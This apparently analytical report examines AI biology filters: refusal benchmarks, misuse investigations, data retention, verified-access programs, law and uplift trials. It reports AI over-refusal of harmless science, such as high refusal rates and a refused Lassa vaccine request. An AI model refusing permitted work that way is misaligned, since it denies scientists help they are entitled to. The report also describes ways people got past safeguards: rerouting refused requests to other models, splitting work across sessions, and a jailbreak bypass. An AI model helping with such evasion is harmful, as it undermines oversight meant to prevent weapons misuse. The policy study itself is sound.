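In all three benchmarks, Claude models were among the strictest on hazards and among the most likely to refuse harmless work, and providers differed greatly on identical prompts. In RefusalBench, the Claude models refused 93.1% of borderline prompts and the other providers' models refused 16.5%. The country where a developer is based made no detectable difference, though the sample was too small to rule one out.

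No system tested refused nearly all hazards while allowing nearly all harmless science. Grok 4.20 came closest in RefusalBench, but it still helped with nearly a fifth of the dual-use prompts, and by July it was refusing fewer of BioTIER's hazards than in May.

Researchers disagree about what the filters detect. Wintermute and colleagues blame surface wording. Weidener and colleagues found that the Claude models' refusals depended heavily on the task, even when the target was a harmless human protein. The models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. They generally refused more often when someone could use the result more directly, a pattern that is hard to explain by the names of dangerous organisms alone.

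Both accounts may be right. A request to design an enzyme states the action in plain words, so a filter can recognise it without understanding the biology. A sequence file doesn't describe its hazard in words, so a filter that had learned to recognise risky actions from their descriptions would miss it.

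## Can a filter tell a scientist's purpose from the text?

A filter can only partly infer a scientist's purpose from the text, because a virologist and an attacker can send the same sentence. A single message may not show who is asking, why, or what else they have asked.

Sometimes scientists don't know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them assumed they were doing basic or defensive research because nobody had told them the program's overall goal. Such a researcher could have honestly given a chatbot a false account of the work.

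A provider can look for clues to purpose in the context a user states, in the whole conversation, and in an account's activity over weeks. How much a clue proves depends on how much more often attackers show it than honest users do:

odds of harm given the clue = odds of harm before × (share of harmful users who show it / share of harmless users who show it)

As an invented example, suppose one biology user in 10,000 means harm, and 90% of attackers hide their location but only 1% of honest users do. Attackers are then 90 times as likely to hide their location, so a hidden location raises the probability of harm from 0.01% to about 0.9%. More than 99% of the people hiding their location are still harmless. In a country where the provider doesn't offer its service, honest users have to hide their location too. Attackers and honest users there are about equally likely to hide it, so a hidden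 location is almost no evidence of purpose.

### Stated context

Anyone can claim a profession. If attackers claim to be vaccine researchers as often as vaccine researchers do, the claim doesn't change the odds that a user is an attacker. Details can still clarify an honest user's question. For example, a brewer who writes "my yeast culture" instead of "my culture" makes the question much easier to classify.

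There is little published evidence on whether claiming a professional role changes refusals, and most of it is indirect. In RefusalBench, changing the system prompt greatly altered some models' refusal rates but barely changed those of the Claude models. Some models therefore respond strongly to unverified context, although a developer's system prompt may influence a model more than a user's own claim does. An academic framing can also backfire, as it did with gpt-oss-safeguard in Shao and colleagues' chemistry experiment.

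Claims about employers can be false as well. One user Anthropic investigated posed as a US defence manufacturer while using Claude to write a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system. Anthropic concluded that the user was in China and had links to a Chinese defence manufacturer. The false claim may not have affected the help Claude gave.

### The whole conversation

A long conversation shows what someone is working on, how far they have got and whether their questions fit their stated purpose. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic could tell from them what the project was, that it was at an early stage and that the research group probably had samples of the virus. It could not tell what anyone would eventually do with the results.

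Users can hide their purpose from a filter by dividing a project across sessions. A group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons spread its work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the full intent. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all.

### Patterns across an account

Some projects look harmful only when someone reads many requests together. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches, each of which Anthropic describes as mundane. Together they formed an effort to get goods around European trade controls, as the manager openly stated in briefings to a director. An account's history can be strong evidence of a user's purpose when the user has stated it somewhere in that history.

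An account may show only part of what a person or group is doing, or it may combine the work of unrelated people. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian group that was building software for attack drones, and eight of the nine contained only ordinary freelance work. In the biology cases, one account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A risk score for that account would have mixed the customers' purposes together.

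### Five cases from biology

Anthropic's report, published on September 10, 2026, covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from online fraud to missile software, and includes five case studies in biology. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries. The company calls the people in these cases working scientists and does not assert that any of them intended harm.

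| Research | What the classifiers did | What else raised concern |
|---|---|---|
| A grant application on the chikungunya virus | Blocked the requests | The work would take place at a military research institute |
| Bird flu and its adaptation to mammals | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models | The plan involved a virus with greater pandemic potential |
| A grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox | Let it through | The laboratory had state links, and a reseller disguised the connection |
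| A collection of animal venom toxins, intended for painkillers and other medicines | Mostly let it through | The state supported the work, and some of the toxins could incapacitate people |
| The redesign of several toxins, largely for medical purposes | Mostly let it through | The researcher asked for deliberately vague descriptions in progress reports |

The chikungunya case shows how a text filter and an account investigation can work together. Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a funding application for gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. The application suggested that civilians would do the research, but at a military institute, which led Anthropic to investigate further.

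Anthropic staff found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer its models. The platform's developers had set it up to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that Anthropic didn't name that model or say whether it answered the requests. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and informed other AI companies and government authorities, but the operator was back within days.

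In the bird flu case, the filters limited the help the researcher got from Claude but didn't stop the research. They blocked high-risk work on the stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole orthopoxvirus application in about an hour, including its central hypothesis and experimental design. Anthropic considered that research equally useful for weakening or strengthening a virus.

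The classifier let the two toxin projects through by design. It targeted known weapons, while these researchers were studying new compounds that might become medicines or poisons. None of the five cases involved Claude Fable 5 or its successors, so they do not show how the much broader biology filter on those models performs.

Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports all of them as potentially concerning, but Anthropic itself describes most as ordinary civilian science and only some as having notable dual-use potential. A user's link to such an institution is therefore, by itself, only weak evidence that their research is cause for concern.

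### What the company could not establish

Anthropic concluded that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use fields. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, on the chikungunya case: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Klein was still concerned that a military institution was doing this kind of research.

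The company banned the accounts in the two toxin cases for using Claude from countries where it doesn't offer service, a breach it could establish without knowing what the research was for. If a scientist were in a supported country, the company would have to base a ban on the research itself or on some other breach of the rules.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that properly judging a researcher's purpose would require examining their publications, their institution and its affiliations, their funding, and any other evidence that the country has an active weapons program. Some of this may appear in a conversation with a chatbot, but most of it is elsewhere.

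Koblentz also gave innocent explanations for the clues Anthropic found. The pathogens are current public health threats, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. The US military also funds research on infectious diseases to protect its troops. Scientists might disguise their access to hide a secret program, or because they want the best available tools for their careers. Koblentz thought it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret weapons program.

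### Evidence that monitoring works

Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological programs, read the report before its release. He told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also read it early and saw in it real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to use advanced AI to build pathogens.

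Both claim more than Anthropic, which did not say it had found a weapons program. The report gives good evidence for a narrower conclusion. One blocked request led investigators to a large hidden platform that they could not have recognised from the request alone, and the bird flu researcher had to use weaker models. Without monitoring, Anthropic might not have learned about the platform or the researcher.

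It is much less clear that the bans stopped anyone. The platform's operator soon returned under new identities, its users kept reaching Claude through other companies, and the chikungunya research continued to advance. The report also can't show how many similar projects Anthropic missed. Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic, which uses it to argue for policies it had already adopted, such as storing conversations and restricting its strongest biology capabilities to trusted users.

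### A private judgement without a public standard

The same facts can also be read as troubling, because a company decided which research was worrying, investigated the scientists, closed their accounts and gave its findings to governments, all under its own rules. Gounder notes that no US law required Anthropic to build the classifier or publish the report.

Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts but objected that these efforts were voluntary and that no US policy requires developers to assess their models for such dangers. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that AI companies and federal officials currently consult each other about risks voluntarily, and that more people are calling for government review. Common Dreams quotes US Representative Greg Casar making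 a similar complaint about relying on companies to block weapons of mass destruction.

These critics mainly worry that a company might do too little. A scientist may worry instead that a company will act on a mistaken suspicion. A law requiring every developer to monitor for biological misuse would address the first problem but could make the second worse, unless it also defined which research counts as concerning and let an outside body hear appeals.

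Secrecy makes such an appeal difficult. Anthropic withheld the scientists' identities because publishing them could expose them to harm, which is a good reason if they are innocent. But without the names, outside experts can't check the publications, affiliations and funding that Koblentz would want to examine.

How much this matters depends on what a suspicion leads to. The blocking rule can justify sending one question to a weaker model even when harm is very unlikely. A ban or a report to a government calls for much stronger evidence, because it can do far more damage to an innocent scientist.

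### Stored conversations and human readers

An investigator can't compare this week's questions with last week's if the provider has deleted them. Many business customers had contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider did not keep their requests or the model's answers. The platform in the chikungunya case used a zero-retention service, so Anthropic could not see its users' conversations.

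Anthropic's 30-day storage rule, introduced with Fable 5, also covers Mythos and later models of similar ability. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the change affects only organisations that had zero retention, because the company already kept consumers' conversations. Automated systems search the stored data for patterns across many requests. By default no employee can read the data, but a small group of approved reviewers can in certain circumstances, such as after an automated flag. A log that reviewers can't alter records each access.

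Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. If its systems flag a conversation on a consumer account for breaching its usage policy, Anthropic keeps the conversation for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. A mistaken flag could leave a scientist's unpublished ideas on the company's servers long after the conversation ended.

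The rule has gaps even as a safety measure. OpenAI expects an attacker to need weeks or months of help, so a 30-day window may hold only part of the exchange. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists only the Fable and Mythos models. The rule therefore excludes every model in the five biology cases, including Opus 5. It also excludes the newer Opus 5.5, which Anthropic treats as able to help make known biological weapons.

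### The privacy objection

Businesses objected to the data retention rule because their conversations can contain medical records, legal advice or trade secrets. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, in part because of European data protection law, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use. A drug company has similar reasons for caution, since its questions may reveal which diseases and compounds it is working on.

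On August 19, 2026, OpenAI offered an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that look for patterns across a customer's conversations without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The conversations stay on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted so that only the customer's keys can unlock them. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert and can use these to decide whether to act against the account.

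Anthropic followed about two weeks later with *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which announced a system that lets customers keep the data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated monitoring still searches a rolling window of traffic, but it sends its flags to the customer's own staff for review. The company planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. Until then, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their internal business applications, though the live classifiers still check every request and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement.

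Letting customers review their own flags should work well for a bank that wants to know whether someone has stolen an employee's login. It works less well if the customer is misusing the model, as the developers of the chikungunya platform were. Checking which customers are eligible reduces that risk, but a large research organisation could still have one dangerous project among hundreds of ordinary ones, and the people reviewing the flags might be connected to it.

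OpenAI's design lets the company act, but on much less information than Anthropic had in its investigations. An alert marked "biology, high severity" might come from work on a vaccine or on a weapon. A customer who wants to appeal, or to show that the work is legitimate, can choose to share the relevant conversations with OpenAI. To contest a mistake, a scientist with unpublished results may therefore have to give up the privacy that the system was meant to protect.

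## Should verified scientists get looser filters, and who decides?

Filters can't reliably identify a scientist's purpose from a conversation, so some providers now check it in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic both run trusted access programs that give looser filters to scientists who provide evidence of who they are and what they work on. There is a good case for giving a verified virologist more help than an anonymous user, but the checks favour large institutions, and a scientist's country can matter as much as the research.

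### OpenAI's programs

OpenAI started its first program in 2025, around the time it put the strict biology monitor on ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company apply through their account representative. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety and security controls and its planned use of the models. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks help with weaponization and other acute risks and monitors for abuse. The program probably opens part of the high-risk dual-use category in the taxonomy behind the ChatGPT agent monitor.

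OpenAI runs a second program, in which organisations apply through a public form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, to use its mainline models for biology. OpenAI checks the applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply on the organisation's behalf. The research also has to fit the institution's mission, so a university hospital studying antivirals should get approval more easily than a marketing firm with the same questions. Approved uses include vaccine development, public-health work, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", which presumably means the checks investors make before they buy into a company.

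The terms put much of the responsibility on the customer. An organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. It must also cover any damages a third party claims from OpenAI over use that breaches the terms, unless it is a government body that can't legally agree to this. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion and without a refund. The form does not specify which filters change on approval, so a laboratory can't tell from it whether requests about a particular kind of experiment would still be blocked.

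OpenAI offers its most capable biology models separately from its mainline models. It introduced GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 and its successor, GPT-Rosalind-6, in October. It directs organisations to GPT-Rosalind if they need more than a mainline model for frontier research. A scientist may therefore need one approval to get fuller answers from a mainline model and another to use a specialist one.

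### Anthropic's program

Anthropic took longer to set up a program for biologists. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers access to Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, and promised a broader program soon. In July, it offered grants for research on rare diseases and told applicants that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions.

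A month later, Anthropic was checking scientists' credentials to offer research teams 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. Each team had to be led by a principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit institution. Biologists and chemists could join but could use only the Opus models. Anthropic had also enrolled the first participants in an access program for life-science professionals, but most other biologists who proved their job could get a discount without getting a looser filter.

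Anthropic described the Life Sciences Verification Program when it released Fable 5.1 in September. Participants use Mythos 5.1, which replaces Fable's broad biology blocks with safeguards suited to professional research and development and keeps every other safeguard in place. A drug developer could therefore get help with molecular design from the strongest model instead of an Opus model, but approval in biology would not unlock help with hacking.

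The program gives a team doing standard work access for a year, while high-risk work needs a separate six-month grant for each project.

A project grant makes sense for dangerous subjects because it ties the looser filter to a purpose that someone has reviewed. A laboratory approved to study how a virus infects cells would not automatically be approved to alter that virus. But research changes direction. A team that gets an unexpected result in month four may need help with an experiment its application didn't cover, and vaccine development usually takes far longer than six months.

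At launch, the program was open only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic developed it with the US government and said the two were coordinating to admit more domestic and international partners. By November 9, Anthropic had expanded the program and was inviting organisations in biomedical research to apply.

The four biology programs differ in what they change:

| Program | Who it is for | What the user gains | What stays |
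|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Special Access Program | Select institutions with a service agreement | More detailed answers on dual-use subjects | Blocks on weaponization and acute risks; monitoring |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations | Mainline models for approved biology work | OpenAI's right to add conditions or suspend access |
| OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind | Organisations doing frontier life-science research | OpenAI's most capable biology models | Safeguards around the model |
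| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals, through their organisations | Mythos, with safeguards for professional research | All safeguards outside the life sciences |

### The case for checking

Verification helps if honest scientists pass the checks much more often than attackers do. In the earlier example, one research request in 10,000 was harmful, a harmful answer did $10 million of expected damage, and a fallback cost a researcher $20. Suppose everyone applies for verification, and the people who pass send 90% of the harmless requests but only 1% of the harmful ones.

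| Group | Harmful share of requests | Expected harm from answering one | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before checks | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | Fall back |
| People who pass | About 1 in 900,000 | About $11 | Answer |
| People who don't pass | About 1 in 1,000 | About $9,900 | Fall back |

On these figures, nine-tenths of the honest research gets through at little extra risk, using the same classifier.

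A small change in the assumptions would reverse this result, however. If the people who pass verification sent 3% of the harmful requests instead of 1%, the expected harm from answering one of their questions would be about $33, and the fallback would again be cheaper. Providers don't know the real share, and it could be high among the most worrying attackers. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Such a scientist would pass any check of identity, employer and professional purpose.

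State programs raise the same difficulty, because an institution that supported a dangerous project would presumably vouch for its staff. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, the working scientists in Anthropic's September threat report included virologists with ties to military institutions.

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a response based on how banks combat money laundering. A bank verifies a customer's identity when the account opens, then watches the transactions. According to the paper, each measure fails without the other, because an identity check can't detect gradual misuse and monitoring can't attribute misuse to an unidentified customer.

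Applied to biology, the proposal has three tiers. The first establishes who the researcher is and which institution is accountable for them. The second screens the model's output, and the third analyses the researcher's behaviour over time. Universities and companies already vet scientists through hiring, training, and biosafety and ethics reviews, so an AI company could rely on that vetting instead of investigating each person itself.

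This would make verification cheaper and give a provider someone to call when an account shows unusual activity. But it depends on the quality of the institution. A biosafety committee mainly judges whether a laboratory can do an experiment safely, not whether an AI model should help design it.

Relying on institutions to vouch for scientists could also weaken monitoring. If a verified laboratory reviewed its own flagged conversations, as Anthropic's new privacy arrangement for businesses allows, it would be the first to judge whether a scientist it had vouched for was misusing the model. An outside reviewer would be a better check for the highest-risk projects, but would reduce privacy.

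Even with good monitoring, the provider has to decide what stays blocked. Under SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark, models should answer the middle tier of questions only for verified researchers and refuse the most dangerous tier for almost everyone. OpenAI permanently blocks weaponization requests for similar reasons. Nearly every scientist would gain little from answers to such questions, so even a thorough check of the user would rarely justify answering.

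### Who gets left out

In the example above, the checks make requests from honest scientists who don't pass more suspect, even though the scientists themselves haven't changed. Before the checks, one request in 10,000 from their group was harmful. Afterwards it is about one in 1,000, because most of the honest users have moved to the group that passed.

Scientists often fail the checks only because they have a small laboratory or none, which makes it hard to justify denying them looser filters. An independent researcher can't prove an organisational affiliation, and a startup may have no record of biosafety reviews. OpenAI's 2025 program excluded anyone without a service agreement.

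The requirements in the newer OpenAI form could favour large employers. Applicants tick the statements that apply to their organisation, which include having a way to report misconduct anonymously, separating the duties of staff with privileged access, and naming someone to lead the response to insider threats. A pharmaceutical company has departments for this, but in a three-person company the founder might be the scientist, the administrator and the insider-threat lead, and staff could easily work out who had filed a report. The promise to cover third-party damages is also a much greater risk for a company with little money.

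These conditions exist because one bad actor can more easily exploit a small group with no internal controls, and a stolen login for a verified account would be more valuable than an ordinary one. But the conditions measure how an organisation is run, which is only loosely related to whether its research is dangerous.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which covers security work, is open to far more people. It accepts customers on any paid Claude plan, including Pro, so a self-employed security tester can apply from a personal account. For Mythos in biology, by contrast, the company invites organisations to apply. In October 2026, Anthropic divided the security program into three levels of access across its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

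Part of the difference may be justified. A pandemic could do more damage than most cyberattacks, and a company can patch software faster than a country can vaccinate its population. But the cyber program shows that Anthropic can assess individuals and offer them partial access. A biologist working alone might not need Mythos for high-risk virology. Partial access that covered, say, protein design for ordinary drug targets would help many small laboratories at much less risk.

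Country limits are harder for a scientist to overcome than paperwork. One researcher wrote on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, about being refused help with a Lassa fever vaccine for Nigeria. Lassa fever is a viral disease that rats spread to people in West Africa, and it can cause severe bleeding. The virus is on the US government's list of select agents, which laboratories must register to possess, so a filter for dangerous organisms would very likely flag work on the vaccine.

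A single account can't show how often this happens, and the refusal may have been reasonable based on the text alone. Verification ought to solve cases like this. But when Anthropic's program began, a laboratory in Lagos could not have joined it, however good its evidence. The people most at risk from a disease often live far from the institutions that find verification easiest, so a program limited by country withholds help where some vaccines are needed most.

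Limiting access by country has a security rationale. A US company can check an American university's records more easily than a foreign institution's, and US authorities can investigate if something goes wrong. This supports starting in the United States but is a weaker reason to keep access limited to it, since research funders, public-health agencies and established universities could vouch for many foreign laboratories.

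### How the providers reply

OpenAI acknowledges the main complaint, that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work, and explains that it chose a conservative approach to dual-use questions. It says trusted access lets it keep the safeguards strict for the public while helping scientists it has vetted. This helps the scientists who are admitted but doesn't reduce the friction for the rest.

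When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August, it promised professional researchers trusted access and said it was investing significantly in finding a responsible way to give biologists its most advanced models. In the meantime, researchers without that access could use Opus models, with free subscriptions for some teams and up to $50,000 in credits per project.

As Fable has improved, Opus has become a poorer substitute for it, so being left out of the program is now a bigger disadvantage. The free subscriptions don't address this, because they give a biologist more use of Opus, the weaker model.

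Both companies could answer their critics better by publishing how many organisations apply, how many they approve, how long decisions take and which countries applicants come from. Outsiders could then tell a cautious program from one that mainly serves large customers. Rejected scientists would also benefit from being told why and from a review by someone who did not make the first decision.

### The suspension of June 2026

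A government can override a company's decision about who gets access. On June 12, 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US Commerce Department issued an order restricting foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's new models. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that Anthropic then cut off access for everyone. Until then, Anthropic presumably had little need to know its users' nationalities, and it could hardly have checked them all within days.

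The reason for the order was a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards that someone could use to find software vulnerabilities, not anything the model had done in biology. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on July 1 with a new classifier aimed at that bypass. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

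Biologists lost the model for nearly three weeks because of a fault in a different filter. This probably had little effect on their biology questions, since nearly all of those had already been going to Opus 4.8. It had more effect on their other work, such as writing software to analyse data.

The order also shows that a nationality rule fits poorly with how laboratories work. A program like Anthropic's assesses a team and its institution. Many American research teams include foreign students and postdoctoral researchers, so a nationality rule could give two people on the same approved project different access. It would also do nothing to stop an American with bad intentions.

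Governments have information that companies lack. Intelligence agencies may know which institutions belong to a foreign weapons program, which Anthropic could not establish for the scientists in its own investigation. A government role in verification is therefore useful, and Anthropic's biology program already includes one. The risk is that trade policy will influence decisions about scientists, or that a laboratory abroad will have to wait for approval from a government it can't appeal to.

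Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies on a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It is meant to help companies and governments judge when a bypass calls for new safeguards or restrictions on access. With such a scale, a government might have been able to compare the June bypass with earlier ones before it acted. The scale would not measure the harm done by blocking legitimate research, and nobody has announced one that would.

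ERP Today advises companies to plan for a future in which the most powerful models are not automatically available to every user, region or workflow. The same advice applies to laboratories, which would be unwise to build a year-long project around a model they could lose access to within hours.

### What the law requires

The sets of rules most relevant to these filters are the European Union's and California's. Both cover catastrophic misuse, but neither specifies which biology content a company should block.

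The European Commission published the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the binding AI Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Every signatory to the chapter must assess these models for four risks, including CBRN weapons.

Signatories to the code must define how much risk they consider acceptable, keep each model within that limit, and make their safeguards robust to attacks such as jailbreaks. The code's examples of safeguards include filtering a model's inputs and outputs and limiting access to vetted users. A developer can therefore use a biology classifier and a verification program to meet its commitments, or choose other measures that work well enough.

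A second EU code, which Anthropic signed in July 2026, covers the transparency of AI-generated content. It led the company to add an invisible watermark to Claude's text, but it doesn't affect what scientists may ask.

California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins found that US policy lacked a duty to assess models, and SB 53 partly fills that gap.

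SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own published framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require a classifier, but if a company commits in its framework to running a biology filter, switching the filter off could break the law. A company that makes only vague commitments faces less legal risk, so developers have some reason to avoid specific ones.

SB 53 also contains a version of the uplift principle. A model's answer does not count towards catastrophic risk if substantially similar information is publicly available from a source other than an AI model. A company that blocks textbook biology therefore can't easily claim that the law requires it to.

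Neither the code nor SB 53 limits how often a filter may block harmless questions or requires a developer to publish how often it does. Neither gives verified scientists a right to looser filters. A developer could therefore refuse every question about biology and still comply with both.

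## Does filtering help if the knowledge is available elsewhere?

A common objection to moderation filters is that blocking an answer achieves nothing if the user can get it somewhere else. SB 53's exemption for public information rests on the same idea. The objection has two versions, one about the scientific literature and the web, and the other about open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run the models without the developers' filters.

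Controlled trials have tested the first version, and their results depend heavily on the kind of work. The second version has become harder to dismiss as open-weight models have improved.

### Facts and practical help

A brewer whose fermentation has stopped can look up possible causes in any brewing handbook. A chatbot with the brewer's temperature records and a photo of the tank may pick out the right cause in a minute and suggest what to try next. The handbook and the chatbot both rely on public facts, but the chatbot applies them to the brewer's own problem. Anthropic makes this argument about weapons, saying that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information and that a website can't help in real time when something goes wrong.

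Sceptics reply that the hard part of biology is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by doing and can't easily put into words, such as judging by eye when a culture is ready. If they are right, a novice would get stuck with or without a chatbot, and a filter would prevent little. An attacker would also need a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed.

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examined how eight AI companies tested for this danger and found that the tests did not fully address either objection. Most of the tests were questions that the model answered on its own. Ho and Berg think that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous because it doesn't show what a person could do with the model's help. Researchers measure that with uplift trials, in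 which some participants can use a model and others have only the internet.

### Trials on paper and on screen

Uplift has been clearest in work done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices difficult problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the benchmarks had scores from experts working without models, and the assisted novices beat the experts on three of them. Models working alone often did better than the assisted novices, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities.

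The comparison group could use anything on the web except AI tools, so the web alone clearly was not as helpful. But the test problems had known answers, and participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their effort.

Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. This is weak evidence about current filters because only 11% of them used Claude Opus 4, the first Claude model to run behind Anthropic's weapons classifiers.

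Planning an attack involves more than answering questions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon trial in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for fictional attacks. One group had only a search engine, and another had an unreleased model from the start. A third wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

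Amazon counted uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and was at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and biology showed the least uplift of the four CBRN domains. Amazon then trained the model not to give the kinds of help that had caused the uplift and updated its moderation filter. On a retest, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is direct evidence that safeguards can reduce uplift, but Amazon made both changes together, so the filter's share of the effect is unknown.

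Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, by contrast, found substantial uplift in biology. The two trials used different models, tasks and grading rules, any of which could explain the difference in results. Model quality probably matters a lot, since Anthropic notes that a similar experiment in 2023 found no significant difference.

A much smaller trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* compared Beam with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. Twenty novices each used one of the two models and had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and one participant earned about 85% of the Kimi group's combined score. Beam's developers concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial was too small to support that conclusion, and it had no internet-only group, so it could not measure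 how much either model helps beyond web access alone.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Practical work is harder to test, and the largest public trial found much less uplift. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone on tasks that together model how to produce a virus, in this case a type used in gene therapy. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. About half could use the leading models of the time as well as the web, and the rest had only the web.

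Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

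The models in this trial ran without safety classifiers, so the result also gives a rough idea of how much a perfect filter could have prevented. That was probably not much for novices doing laboratory work with mid-2025 models.

A lack of manual skill explains only part of the result. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report an analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. One task required people to choose pieces of DNA on a computer before they assembled anything by hand. The original study had credited 56 people in the model group with requesting the right pieces, but only 12 of them succeeded.

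Many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people started their last attempt with pieces and a method that could have worked, so the success rate for the manual part may have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%. The models' advice had often been wrong on a step that takes no manual skill.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they handle badly written questions better. The 2025 trial is therefore weak evidence about what a novice could do with a current model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. That gap could narrow as the advice improves, although a model still can't do the physical work.

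These trials all studied novices, so they can't show how much a model would help experts. Anthropic, however, widened Fable's filter partly out of concern about well-resourced groups. A trained biologist already has the manual skills that the novices lacked and might need help only with analysis, where models have helped most. If so, a filter would be more useful against experts than the laboratory result suggests.

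### When another model will answer

The trials undermine the claim that a search engine is as good as a model, but they don't address the objection about other models. In September 2026, the biologists Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick gave several open-weight models a question that Claude Opus 5.5 had refused to answer, and published the results on bede.im as *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026).

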